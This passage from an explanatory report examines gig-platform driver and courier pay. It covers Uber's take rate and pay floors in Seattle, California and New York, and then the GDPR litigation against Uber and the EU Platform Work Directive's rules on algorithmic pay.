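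Len Sherman of Columbia Business School compared the amounts Uber reported for insurance and operating expenses on 100 rides by the same driver in the same Tesla, all from Ithaca to Syracuse Airport, about 60 miles. The amount ranged from $13.75 to $50. It was about $3 higher when the fare was $10 above average, and $4.30 higher when the driver's pay was $10 below average. The time of day and the day of the week made no significant difference.

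Accident risk shouldn't depend on how little the driver earns, so the insurance charge on a receipt looks more like a way of dividing up Uber's margin than the cost of insuring that trip. Uber's reported total for insurance could still be accurate, since one driver's trips on one route are weak evidence about it. But researchers shouldn't rely on such receipts to calculate a take rate after insurance.

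### Whether Uber's share is rising, and whether pay is falling

In earlier work, Sherman found that Uber's share of US fares rose from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024. In June 2026, he published an analysis of about 50,000 trips by three long-serving drivers. According to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, the drivers were in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, and the gap between fares and pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut payouts, then grew sharply after upfront pricing began in 2022. By 2026, Uber was keeping more than half of fares. Uber replied that Sherman "relies on a few individual stories" and that its take rate in the third quarter of 2025 was about 21% after insurance and third-party costs.

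Three drivers are too few to represent the country, but insurance doesn't fully explain the difference between Sherman's figure and Uber's. Uber says insurance takes 15% of the average fare in Texas and 17% in Florida. Subtracting that from 50% leaves 33% to 35%, so taxes, fees and other costs would have to take at least another 12 percentage points to reach 21%. If they don't, Uber keeps a larger share from these three drivers than from the average one.

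*Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), a report by a drivers' union, used a larger dataset of 1.4 million trips from drivers' tax records and also found an increase, with Uber's average take per trip rising sharply from $4.69 in 2019.

Upfront pricing may not have caused the increase in Uber's share. Kala's study is the only one of these with a comparison group, and she estimates that the new fares lowered passengers' prices by more than they lowered drivers' pay. Uber's margin per trip would then have shrunk relative to markets that kept the old rates. Uber's share could still have risen in both groups of markets for other reasons, such as insurance costs or weaker competition.

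Drivers' pay can rise even when the platform's take rate does. Gridwise, which makes an earnings-tracking app for drivers, found that average US ride-hailing prices rose by 9.6% in 2025 and drivers' hourly pay by 3.6%, according to Consumer Reports. Consumer prices rose by 2.7%, so drivers were slightly better off, though their pay grew much more slowly than fares. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* (2026) reports that gross pay per trip then reached a record $15.78, while average platform fees per trip rose by 14% in a year at Uber and by 26% at Lyft. The record isn't adjusted for inflation since the previous peak in 2021, and a shift toward premium rides probably raised both fares and fees.

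None of these US figures measures the time drivers spend waiting, which the British study found to matter most. In its reply to Sherman, Uber said that the median US driver earns more than $30, including tips, per "utilized" hour, which counts only engaged time. At the British drivers' 53% utilization, $30 would be about $16 per logged-in hour.

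## Why higher pay per job may not raise hourly earnings

A worker's hourly earnings depend on how many jobs she gets as well as on what each one pays:

hourly earnings = (pay per job + tip per job) × jobs per hour.

A courier who makes two deliveries an hour, each with $5 in base pay and a $7 tip, earns 2 × $12 = $24 an hour. Suppose a new law raises her base pay to $12 per delivery, but her tips fall to $4 and she now gets only three deliveries every two hours. She still earns 1.5 × $16 = $24 an hour, although her base pay per delivery has more than doubled. She may be worse off, because she pays for the fuel she burns between jobs.

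### How new workers can cancel a raise

Suppose 100 couriers share 200 orders an hour, and the number of orders stays the same after the raise. At first, each courier still gets two orders an hour and earns $32 instead of $24. But if anyone can join the app, which economists call free entry, and plenty of people would deliver for $24 an hour, new couriers keep logging on until 133 people share the 200 orders and each earns $24 again. Couriers as a group now receive $3,200 an hour instead of $2,400, but the extra $800 only pays for the time of 33 more people to make the same number of deliveries.

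Entry is rarely that free, since some people will join only if the work pays noticeably better than it did. If ε is again the elasticity of labor supply, this time for the number of couriers, hourly earnings in the example settle at

$24 × (4/3)^(1/(1 + ε)).

If ε = 0, nobody joins and couriers keep the full $32. They end up with $27.70 if ε = 1 and $25.40 if ε = 4.

*Delivering Higher Pay?* (An, Garin and Kovak, 2025) describes a 2023 finding by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle that when Uber raised pay per trip, more drivers came and each waited longer between trips. The longer waits offset the higher pay, so hourly earnings did not change. Kala's estimates for Upfront Fares fit the same mechanism in reverse, with lower pay per trip and shorter waits.

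A fall in orders can also cancel a raise. If the platform in the example admits nobody new but orders drop from 200 to 150 an hour, couriers earn $24 again. In the model that An and colleagues use, minimum pay per job therefore raises earnings only if something limits entry and a 1% increase in pay reduces demand for couriers by less than 1%. The second condition seems to hold in New York ride-hailing, where a study they cite found that a 1% higher price reduced trips on a route by 0.68%.

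### Seattle's floor per delivery

Seattle's law took effect on January 13, 2024. For each delivery, it required platforms to pay at least $0.44 per engaged minute plus $0.74 per engaged mile, and never less than $5, not counting tips and bonuses. The minimum for a 20-minute, 3-mile delivery was therefore $11.02. Median base pay per delivery in the city rose from $3.50 to $11.61.

An and colleagues studied the law's effects using records from the earnings-tracking app Gridwise, which covered 2.8 million jobs by 5,930 workers in Washington State between August 2023 and July 2024. They compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle before the law with those who had worked mainly elsewhere in the state, excluding couriers who worked only in Seattle's suburbs. The two groups followed parallel trends in the months before January 2024. If they would have continued to do so without the law, the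 difference that appeared afterward is the law's effect.

The main results are for the busier half of couriers, 377 in Seattle and 908 elsewhere.

| Busier Seattle couriers | Before the law | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tip per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and later adjustments, per delivery | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total per delivery | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
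| Deliveries per month, for those still working | 106 on average | −26% |
| Monthly delivery earnings | $1,072 | None after the first month |

The effect on these couriers' base pay looks small next to the citywide jump because they made about half their deliveries in suburbs that the law didn't cover. Total pay per delivery rose by 34%, but the number of deliveries fell by 26%, which left total pay almost unchanged (1.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.99). In the first month, before deliveries fell, earnings were about $175 higher, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026).

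An and colleagues found no sign that couriers spent fewer hours on the apps, although that estimate is imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, which have detailed enough records to measure this, the wait between deliveries had been 6 or 7 minutes and grew by about 5 minutes. Utilization fell by 11 percentage points, and couriers drove about a quarter of a mile farther to the next pickup.

Occasional couriers may have done better. Their pay per delivery rose about as much, and their number of deliveries didn't fall. The estimated gain in their monthly earnings is about 30%, but that is only about $20 and isn't statistically significant.

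The evidence that new couriers caused the longer waits is weaker than the evidence on earnings. Within three months, newcomers were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the data, while elsewhere in the state established couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. But relative to the size of each market, newcomers made about as many deliveries in Seattle as elsewhere. Their share was larger in Seattle because established couriers there made far fewer deliveries. Newcomers may have taken work from them in a shrinking market, or the drop may be mostly because customers ordered less. A "newcomer" could also be an experienced courier who had only just installed Gridwise.

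Customers had reasons to order less and tip less. DoorDash, Uber Eats and Instacart added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, and Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting customers tip at checkout. Tips fell most on those two apps. An and colleagues calculate that the law would have raised monthly earnings if tips per delivery had stayed the same. They aren't sure whether the platforms removed the tip option for business reasons or to turn couriers against the law. If the motive was political, tips might recover once the platforms accept the law as permanent. But if entry were completely free, better tips would also attract more couriers, and longer waits between deliveries would cancel that gain too.

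### Why Seattle's own figures look better

Seattle's Office of Labor Standards published the city's first evaluation, *Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report*, in April 2026. It uses records that the five largest delivery companies must submit, covering 92,801 workers from January 2024 to June 2025. The average account received $274.68 a week in base pay for 11.48 hours online. Subtracting $69.06 for mileage leaves $17.91 an hour, and adjusting for other expenses leaves $15.98. With tips and bonuses, the figure is $19.98.

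The city compares the $15.98 with outside estimates from before the law, which were as low as $3.17 an hour. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the $15.98 leaves out tips, which fell after the law and had made up as much as half of earnings before it. The city has no company records from before the law took effect, and it makes no claim about cause and effect in its report.

By contrast, DoorDash told GeekWire that its Seattle drivers earned over 20% less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023. It has also argued that the law led to nearly a million fewer orders, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. The city reports that weekly orders grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but both periods came after the law took effect, and the city also reports that orders fell in the first weeks.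 Orders may have dropped in early 2024 and then partly recovered, which would make both claims about orders correct.

The city objects that Gridwise users are a small, self-selected group of heavy users. That is a good reason not to apply the study's result to the whole workforce, especially as occasional couriers may have gained, but it is a weaker objection to the comparison itself, since the couriers outside Seattle also used Gridwise. DoorDash's hourly figure covers all its drivers but has no comparison city, and DoorDash has an interest in the law's repeal. The best available evidence for couriers who deliver a lot is therefore An and colleagues' finding of no lasting gain in the first six months. The city's figures suggest some improvement after that, since pay per hour online, after expenses and inflation, rose 4.2% in a year.

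Figures from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards also show how much waiting affects hourly earnings under a single pay rule. Base pay averaged $30.12 per engaged hour after mileage, nearly twice the average per hour online. Pay per hour online ranged from $12.09 to $25.37 across companies, and the city attributes the gap mainly to differences in unpaid waiting. The company with the highest pay per hour online schedules most of its work in advance.

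### California's floor on engaged time

Proposition 22 guarantees drivers at least 120% of the minimum wage for engaged time, plus a mileage payment (35 cents a mile by 2024). This floor applies to a driver's total over two weeks, rather than to each job as in Seattle, and the platform pays any shortfall.

*Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,370 trips by 1,088 Gridwise users over two weeks in January 2022. It counted all working time, including waiting, and subtracted expenses.

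| Median net earnings per working hour | Without tips | With tips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger drivers in Los Angeles and San Francisco | $7.12 | $9.09 |
| Passenger drivers in Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $10.64 | $12.94 |
| Delivery workers in Los Angeles and San Francisco | $5.93 | $13.62 |
| Delivery workers in Boston, Chicago and Seattle | $0.48 | $9.87 |

The guarantee seems to have made a difference for delivery couriers. In California, about two-thirds of DoorDash couriers and half of Uber Eats couriers received top-ups, compared with 5% of Uber's passenger drivers. The floor was so low that Uber's pay already met it for most passenger drivers. That doesn't explain why they earned less than drivers elsewhere, and two weeks of data from five different cities can't separate the law's effect from local prices and demand. But even with a guarantee above the minimum wage, the typical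 driver earned well below the minimum wage once waiting time and expenses were counted.

### New York's formula and the lockouts

New York City tries to make platforms pay for ride-hailing drivers' waiting time through the rate per trip. The minimum is

pay per trip = (miles × rate per mile)/U_d + (minutes × rate per minute)/U_t,

where U_d and U_t are the shares of drivers' total miles and total time that they spend with a passenger. (Driving to the pickup doesn't count, so these shares are lower than utilization as defined earlier.) If drivers have a passenger half the time, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates must pay $40. New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the formula was meant to give Uber and Lyft a reason to keep drivers busy, mainly by not signing up too many of them.

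Instead, the companies kept signing up new drivers and at times locked working drivers out of the apps. The lockouts happened in 2019 and again in 2024, when Uber began in May and Lyft soon followed, according to PYMNTS. Suppose drivers are logged in for 10,000 hours and have a passenger for 5,200 of them, or 52%. If the companies lock drivers out for 400 of the idle hours, the same 5,200 hours are 54% of the remaining 9,600. The 400 hours no longer count, even though drivers may still spend them in their cars waiting for work.

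Until 2025, the commission used a single value of U for time and distance, which it reviewed every January. It set U at 58% if drivers had been with passengers for at least 53% of the previous year's logged-in time, and at the actual share otherwise. A trip worth $20 at the basic rates had to pay $34.48 when U was 58%, but $38.46 when it was 52%, almost 12% more. Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* explains that the lockouts let the companies avoid paying for downtime by making drivers look busier. Competition made the problem worse because drivers locked out of one app moved to the other, which then had too many idle drivers and a reason to start its own lockouts.

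In 2025 the commission fixed U_t at 53.3% and U_d at 68.5%, based on the last 12 months without lockouts, and ended the automatic reviews. A company must now give drivers 72 hours' notice before shutting them out for a day, and must let them keep working for 16 hours once they have logged in. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Uber and Lyft objected that the city was interfering with their business. Lyft also warned that higher pay and weaker demand would leave too many drivers, raise prices and perhaps force it to remove drivers from the app. The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence for them.

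Splitting the rate also changed which trips pay well. According to the commission's *Driver Pay Rates*, the minimum per mile fell from $1.414 to $1.241 on August 1, 2025, and the minimum per minute rose from $0.605 to $0.659. Minimum pay for a 30-minute trip rose by 32 cents if the trip was 7.5 miles long, but fell by almost a dollar if it was 15 miles long. Since March 2026 the rates have been $1.283 and $0.681, according to the commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). At those rates, the minimum for the shorter trip is about $30.

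With fixed shares, a company can no longer reduce its minimum pay by locking drivers out. But it also no longer faces higher rates when drivers sit idle, unless the commission changes them. A driver who has a passenger 53.3% of the time is entitled to $21.78 in per-minute pay for each logged-in hour, plus mileage. If she has a passenger only 40% of the time, that per-minute pay falls to $16.34 an hour.

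### New York's couriers

New York set a pay floor for restaurant couriers that covers logged-in time more directly. The rate has been $22.13 an hour since April 2026, according to the City of New York's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers*. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) describes two ways to comply. Under the Standard Method, a platform must pay each courier at least this rate for engaged time, and it must pay all couriers combined at least this rate for their total logged-in time. If its couriers are logged in for 1,000 hours and engaged for 800, the platform owes $22,130 in total. It must distribute $17,704 of this according to each courier's engaged hours, but it can decide who gets the rest.

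Under the Alternative Method, the platform pays only for engaged time, but at a higher rate, $36.88 an hour ($22.13/0.6). At 60% utilization, the two methods cost the same. Below that, the Alternative Method is cheaper, so the city allows it only if utilization is at least 53%, with exceptions for two pay periods a year. This requirement took effect in April 2024, four months after the city started enforcing the floor. BK Reader's *Delivery Workers Receive Significant Boost in Pay* reports that in the first quarter of 2024 the average courier was still paid less than the hourly minimum because the requirement didn't yet apply.

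The platforms' monthly reports to the city show a very different result from Seattle's.

| Weekly averages | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform pay per delivery | $3.58 | $8.28 |
| Tip per delivery | $3.84 | $1.18 |
| Deliveries per logged-in hour | 1.41 | 2.54 |
| Earnings per logged-in hour, with tips | $10.48 | $24.03 |
| Utilization | 44% | 80% |
| Couriers who made a delivery | 75,865 | 71,404 |
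| Couriers who logged in but made none | 31,066 | 2,446 |

Pay and tips together rose by only 27% per delivery, while deliveries per hour rose by 80%. At the old pace of 1.41 deliveries an hour, couriers would have earned $13.34 an hour with the new pay instead of $24.03. So most of the gain came from less waiting, whereas waiting increased in Seattle.

Some of the improvement may be an artifact, because an hour that a courier spent waiting on two apps at once in 2023 was probably counted as two hours, which would make the old hourly figure too low. The comparison also has no control group and doesn't adjust for inflation. But these problems are unlikely to explain a doubling of hourly earnings or a 26% increase in the hours couriers spent on deliveries.

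Per delivery, the same reports show that couriers got roughly $2 more, the platforms' margin after courier pay fell by $2.11, and restaurants paid 52 cents more. Customers paid $2.06 more in fees but tipped $2.67 less, so they paid about 60 cents less in fees and tips combined. These figures leave out any change in menu prices.

Tips fell because Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip option to after delivery in the same week that the city began enforcing the pay floor. Since January 2026, a new law has required the apps to offer tipping before or during checkout. According to the department's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026), average tips rose within four weeks from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery, still below the $3.66 of November 2023. Hourly earnings with tips have reached $27.32.

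The floor also needs enforcement. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over underpaid and late wages in New York, according to the opinion piece *New York protects gig workers. California does not* (Peterson, 2026).

### What each floor leaves the platform free to change

A platform that maximizes profit treats a pay floor as a constraint, and it can adjust anything the constraint doesn't cover.

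| Floor | What the law fixes | What the platform can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle delivery | Pay for each job | Fees, tip screens, number of couriers and so their waiting time |
| California | Pay per engaged hour over two weeks | The same, and the pay for any single job |
| New York ride-hailing | Pay per trip, raised to cover average waiting | Number of drivers, and who gets the trips |
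| New York delivery (Standard Method) | Total pay for all logged-in time | Who may log in and when, and who gets the extra pay |

A pay floor therefore has to cover what matters to workers, which is closer to earnings per logged-in hour after expenses than to pay per job. Other governments face the same choice of what to measure. In 2024, Jacobs and colleagues listed Australia, Brazil and British Columbia among the places considering pay rules.

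But paying for logged-in time makes it expensive to let anyone log in. If the platform in the first example did so and had to pay $32 for every logged-in hour, it would owe money to everyone in the city who preferred that wage to their present job, even when there were no orders to deliver. A law can hardly guarantee both hourly pay and the freedom to log in at any time unless somebody pays for unlimited waiting.

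Seattle and New York made opposite choices about waiting time and platform access, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Seattle's law gives workers a right to access the platform and forbids penalties for refusing offers, but it doesn't make the platform pay for waiting. New York makes delivery platforms pay for waiting and lets them limit access. The platforms responded mainly by having couriers sign up for scheduled shifts and restricting unscheduled logins.

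Instacart and Shipt, two grocery delivery companies, have said they would limit access too. New York City extended its minimum pay for couriers to their workers in January 2026, phasing in the rules on waiting time later in the year. The companies argued that their workers don't really wait, because they choose from an open list of orders instead of receiving one offer at a time. Instacart workers told the city that they wait 10 to 15 minutes for an acceptable order in slow areas, and the department concluded that this waiting was work.

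### Who gains and who loses when platforms cap access

Couriers who keep their access gain the most, since they earn more per delivery and wait less. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection argues that almost nobody lost paid work, because the drop in courier numbers was mostly among people who had logged in but made no deliveries that week. This argument is largely convincing for couriers already on the apps, although someone who found nothing acceptable one week might have worked the next. The reports' figures can't include people who applied for an account and never got one.

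How much an excluded person loses depends on her alternatives. In the first example, a cap keeps out 33 people who would have delivered for $24 an hour. Someone who can earn $23 in a shop loses $1 an hour, but someone whose next best option pays $12 loses half her hourly earnings. Jacobs and colleagues write that most platform drivers are recent immigrants without better options, so a cap could hurt some of the people the floor is meant to protect. Workers who want an hour of work at short notice also lose, even if they would never have delivered full time. Several grocery workers told the city they feared losing the freedom to log in without restrictions.

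A cap also lets the platform choose who works. After the courier pay floor took effect, DoorDash and Grubhub restricted scheduling and introduced opaque systems for judging workers, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery Worker Minimum Wage Brings Order to Industry, Data Shows* (2024). If a courier's chance of getting a shift depends on how often she accepts offers, refusing a bad one can cost her a whole evening's pay. The hourly floor limits how little she can earn, but it doesn't protect her from heavy orders or unsafe streets. Similarly, New York's protections for ride-hailing drivers still let a company shut out a driver without notice for "excessive cancellation or non-acceptance of dispatches".

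When a city limits entry itself, part of the gain can go to whoever holds the permits. New York issues almost no new ride-hailing licenses except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission says this has expanded the short-term rental market. The commission estimates that a gasoline car costs drivers $1.03 a mile if they rent it and $0.75 if they own it. The pay formula uses an average of $0.85 for all cars, so it pays owners about 10 cents a mile more than their costs and renters about 18 cents less.

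## What the law lets workers see, contest or forbid

Pay floors like those in Seattle and New York limit how little a platform can pay, whatever its software calculates. Other laws may require the platform to explain the calculation, let workers contest the result, or exclude certain data. These laws mostly leave the platform free to maximize profit, but they can change the pay it offers, because the most profitable offer depends on how workers respond and what the platform knows about them.

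In the earlier example of a $20 trip, the platform offers $10, which drivers accept 60% of the time, because it expects to make $6.00 that way and only $5.40 by offering $14. Suppose a law makes the platform show drivers what the customer pays, and some of them start refusing $10. If acceptance falls below 54%, the platform makes more by offering $14, even though the law doesn't mention pay levels. If acceptance falls only to 57%, the platform still offers $10, so drivers learn what the customer pays but aren't offered any more.

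### What Uber has to explain under the GDPR

Two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter for pay. Article 15 entitles people to their personal data and, when software makes significant decisions about them, to meaningful information about the software's logic. Article 22 generally forbids companies from leaving such decisions to software alone, except when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

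On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied these provisions in three cases that London drivers, helped by their union, had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. As Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated their probability of fraud. The court granted most of the requests. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it ruled that assigning rides and calculating prices are automated decisions that a platform must explain.

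The companies had to disclose which factors their software considered and how much each one counted, at an aggregate level. The information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that the GDPR's exception covers the right to a copy of one's data but not the right to know about automated decisions. A platform can therefore probably keep its code and exact formula secret, but not the list of factors or their rough importance.

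The court also limited the right to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš thinks the text allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority had adopted in 2020. A platform might try to avoid the right by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. But under the European guidelines he cites, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token approval doesn't count. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court in that case found Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. Real reviews of pay offers would be expensive. If an employee spent one minute on each of 100,000 offers a day, the platform would need about 208 people working eight-hour shifts.

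The court gave Uber one month to provide the data, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, and held that PDF files don't count as machine-readable. In October 2023, it ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day. That order came in a case about two drivers whom Uber's software had dismissed, so it doesn't show what Uber disclosed about pay. Three years later, researchers were still trying to reconstruct Uber's pay system from trip records.

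Even a complete list of the factors used to set pay wouldn't reveal the algorithm's objective. Two platforms could both report using distance, duration and local demand, in that order of importance, though one fitted its formula to what trips cost drivers and the other to the lowest pay drivers had accepted for similar trips. For a late trip back toward the city, which most drivers want to make anyway, the first might offer $15 and the second $9. A driver who read both lists couldn't tell which platform used which formula, but she could check whether the lists included her own behavior, such as her acceptance rate.

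### The 2026 claim over dynamic pay

On September 2, 2026, the foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective claim against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The claim concerns about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner. TaxiPoint lists the countries as the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. The foundation filed in Amsterdam because it says the Uber company there is jointly responsible for drivers' personal data.

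The *Participation Agreement* that drivers sign to join WIE International's claim against Uber lists three alleged breaches of the GDPR. The foundation claims that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that violate Article 22, that it trained its algorithms on drivers' data without their consent, and that it sent their data to the United States without the required safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023. It wants compensation and an order that Uber stop. The third allegation may be the easiest to prove, because the Dutch regulator already fined Uber €290 million over data transfers in 2024, but it has the least to do with pay.

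On pay, the foundation should have little trouble showing that no human approves each offer. Uber has a better argument that an offer doesn't significantly affect a driver, because drivers see the pay and the destination before they accept or decline. But a driver's income is made up of many such offers, and the 2023 ruling already treated the calculation of prices as significant enough to entitle drivers to an explanation. It would be odd for an Amsterdam court to find the same decision too trivial for Article 22.

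The foundation cannot win just by showing that Uber never asked for consent, because consent is only one of the exceptions. Uber could argue that a contract for rides within minutes needs instant prices. That argument strongly supports having software calculate the fare, but it supports dynamic pay less strongly, because the old rates per mile and minute also produced an instant fare. Even if the court accepted the contract exception, Uber would still have to give drivers a way to reach a human and contest their pay.

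Proving a breach would probably be easier than proving the loss. The agreement defines a driver's financial loss as the difference between what she received and what she would have received without dynamic pay. The Oxford study of British drivers couldn't isolate that difference, and one side commissioned the estimates by the consultancy Oxera. The comparison is also open to dispute because Uber could have lowered its fixed rates instead of introducing dynamic pay. If the court thinks Uber would have done so, it would attribute less of the loss to the breach. The foundation also claims compensation for distress and for loss of control over personal data, which doesn't depend on this comparison.

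If all 241,000 drivers had lost the £5,300 a year that Oxera estimates for affected UK drivers, their losses would total almost £1.3 billion a year. This is only a rough guide, because many of them work in other countries and some may have driven only briefly. Innsworth, a litigation funder, pays for the case and can receive up to 25% of a driver's compensation, or 22.5% for union members, unless Uber ends up paying the fee.

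Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, though it said it had not yet seen the claim. It says its app calculates fares from real-time information about the trip, and that dynamic pricing lets it raise pay for unattractive trips. If true, this answers the suspicion that Uber personalizes pay, but it may not answer the claim under Article 22, which can apply even if the software profiles no one. Uber might reply that the length of a trip isn't personal data about the driver, but its offers also depend on how far away the driver is, and her location is personal data.

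Drivers say that after a long trip, Uber offers them less for the return journey because it calculates that they won't want to drive home empty. An algorithm could do this by using data that shows a particular driver is far from home. It could also make the same low offer without any information about the driver, if it has learned that people accept low pay for trips back toward the city, much as truckers do for loads out of Florida. Only someone with access to the software could tell which explanation is correct.

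A win for the drivers wouldn't necessarily change what Uber's software maximizes. An order to end dynamic pay would, in effect, bring back a published rate. But if the court objects only that drivers didn't consent or had no person to contact, Uber could add a consent screen and an appeals desk and keep the same formula.

### Why the €825 million fine is a different case

On August 17, 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this would be the second-largest fine under the GDPR. The fine concerns account deactivations rather than pay. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings.

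The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and hadn't told drivers enough about them. Uber has since ended the violations and appealed the fine. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints, cites "the complete absence of human intervention" in the driver deactivations.

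The decision should help the pay claim in one way, because it shows that a regulator will impose a very large fine on a platform to enforce Article 22. But deactivation takes away all of a driver's income from Uber at once, so its effect is obviously significant, whereas a low offer costs her a few euros. The remedy is also simpler for deactivations, because they are rare compared with pay offers and Uber can have a person review each one.

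### What the Platform Work Directive adds

Drivers needed years of litigation to find out what the GDPR means for their pay. The European Union's Platform Work Directive has more specific rules, which cover systems that make or support decisions about workers, including the pricing of individual assignments. A platform therefore can't avoid the rules by having a human approve the software's proposals. Most of the rules also protect the self-employed.

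Article 9 is the most useful for anyone who wants to know how a platform sets pay. The platform must disclose the main parameters of its automated decisions and their relative importance, including how a worker's personal data or behavior influences them. It must do so in plain language by the first working day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. A driver could therefore ask whether refusing trips affects her later offers. If the platform answered falsely, it could be fined at the GDPR's upper limit, which for a large company is 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, so it has a much stronger reason to tell the truth to her than to a journalist. However, the platform has to disclose only the main parameters, so it might leave out acceptance history by deciding that it is a minor one.

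Article 7 bars a platform's automated systems from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, from collecting data when she isn't working or offering to work, and from inferring sensitive facts such as migration status, health or union membership. The forged "desperation score" from the Reddit hoax would probably have been illegal insofar as it relied on drivers' crying and arguments. But Article 7 doesn't list a driver's record of accepting and refusing offers, her working hours or an estimate of how badly she needs money. Her record of accepted offers may be all a platform needs to estimate her reservation wage. Recent immigrants often have few other options, so software that predicts acceptance could offer them less without inferring their migration status.

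Under Article 11, workers who object to a decision can get an explanation, talk to a contact person and ask for a review. The platform must reply to a review request in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. This works well when a platform withholds money it owes. It does little for a driver who thinks €9 was too low for a trip, because the platform can explain the fare and leave it unchanged unless some other rule, such as a pay floor, entitles her to more.

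Article 10 covers the system as a whole. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps that may include changing or abandoning the system, but it has no such duty if it finds only that pay is low for everyone. For example, if an evaluation showed that immigrant couriers earn 10% less than others for similar deliveries, the platform might have to add a constraint to its pay algorithm or remove the data that causes the gap.

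Some of the rights depend on whether the worker is an employee, which is one more reason why the directive's presumption of employment matters.

| | Employees | Self-employed workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on personal data (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Information about parameters (Article 9) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation and review (Article 11) | Yes | Yes, except "business users" |
| Protection from systems that create undue pressure or endanger health (Article 12) | Yes | No |
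| Consultation of representatives before major changes (Article 13) | Yes | No |

The exception for business users might deny genuinely self-employed drivers the right to a review. EU law uses the term "business users" for people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary in the course of their business, which is close to how platforms have often described drivers.

Articles 12 and 13 come closest to regulating the choice of objective. A platform may not use its automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employees or endanger their health. This might rule out a bonus that a courier can earn only by riding for 14 hours, however profitable it is. Before a platform introduces or substantially changes these systems, it must inform and consult the employees' representatives. They may bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers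 in the country. The expert could ask what the pay algorithm maximizes and propose something else, but the platform can reject the proposal.

The directive should also make it easier to check what platforms disclose. Under Article 20, platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting each other, which workers could use to compare offers. Under Article 21, courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence. Under Article 17, regulators and workers' representatives can request average income and hours. They could use these figures to calculate hourly earnings for all regular workers, whereas the Oxford study covered only volunteers. The result would depend on whether the hours include waiting time.

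### Most EU countries missed the deadline

Only four member states put the directive into national law by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to Stawiska's EUobserver article *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published a work plan. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

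A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries, not including Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). They wrote that about half of the remaining 24 were debating legislation and that France was still drafting its law. Both work for Human Rights Watch, which has urged governments to adopt the rules. On deadline day, the European Commission asked member states to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

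The delay matters because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country turns it into national law. A courier in Tallinn should now be able to ask a platform for the main parameters of her pay under the new rules, while a courier in Paris still has to rely on the GDPR. Unions also fear that some countries will use the new laws to weaken existing protections. Under the directive, implementing it is not a valid reason to do that, but a government could still claim another reason. It is too early to measure whether any of this affects pay.

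### Trip receipts in Colorado and Minnesota

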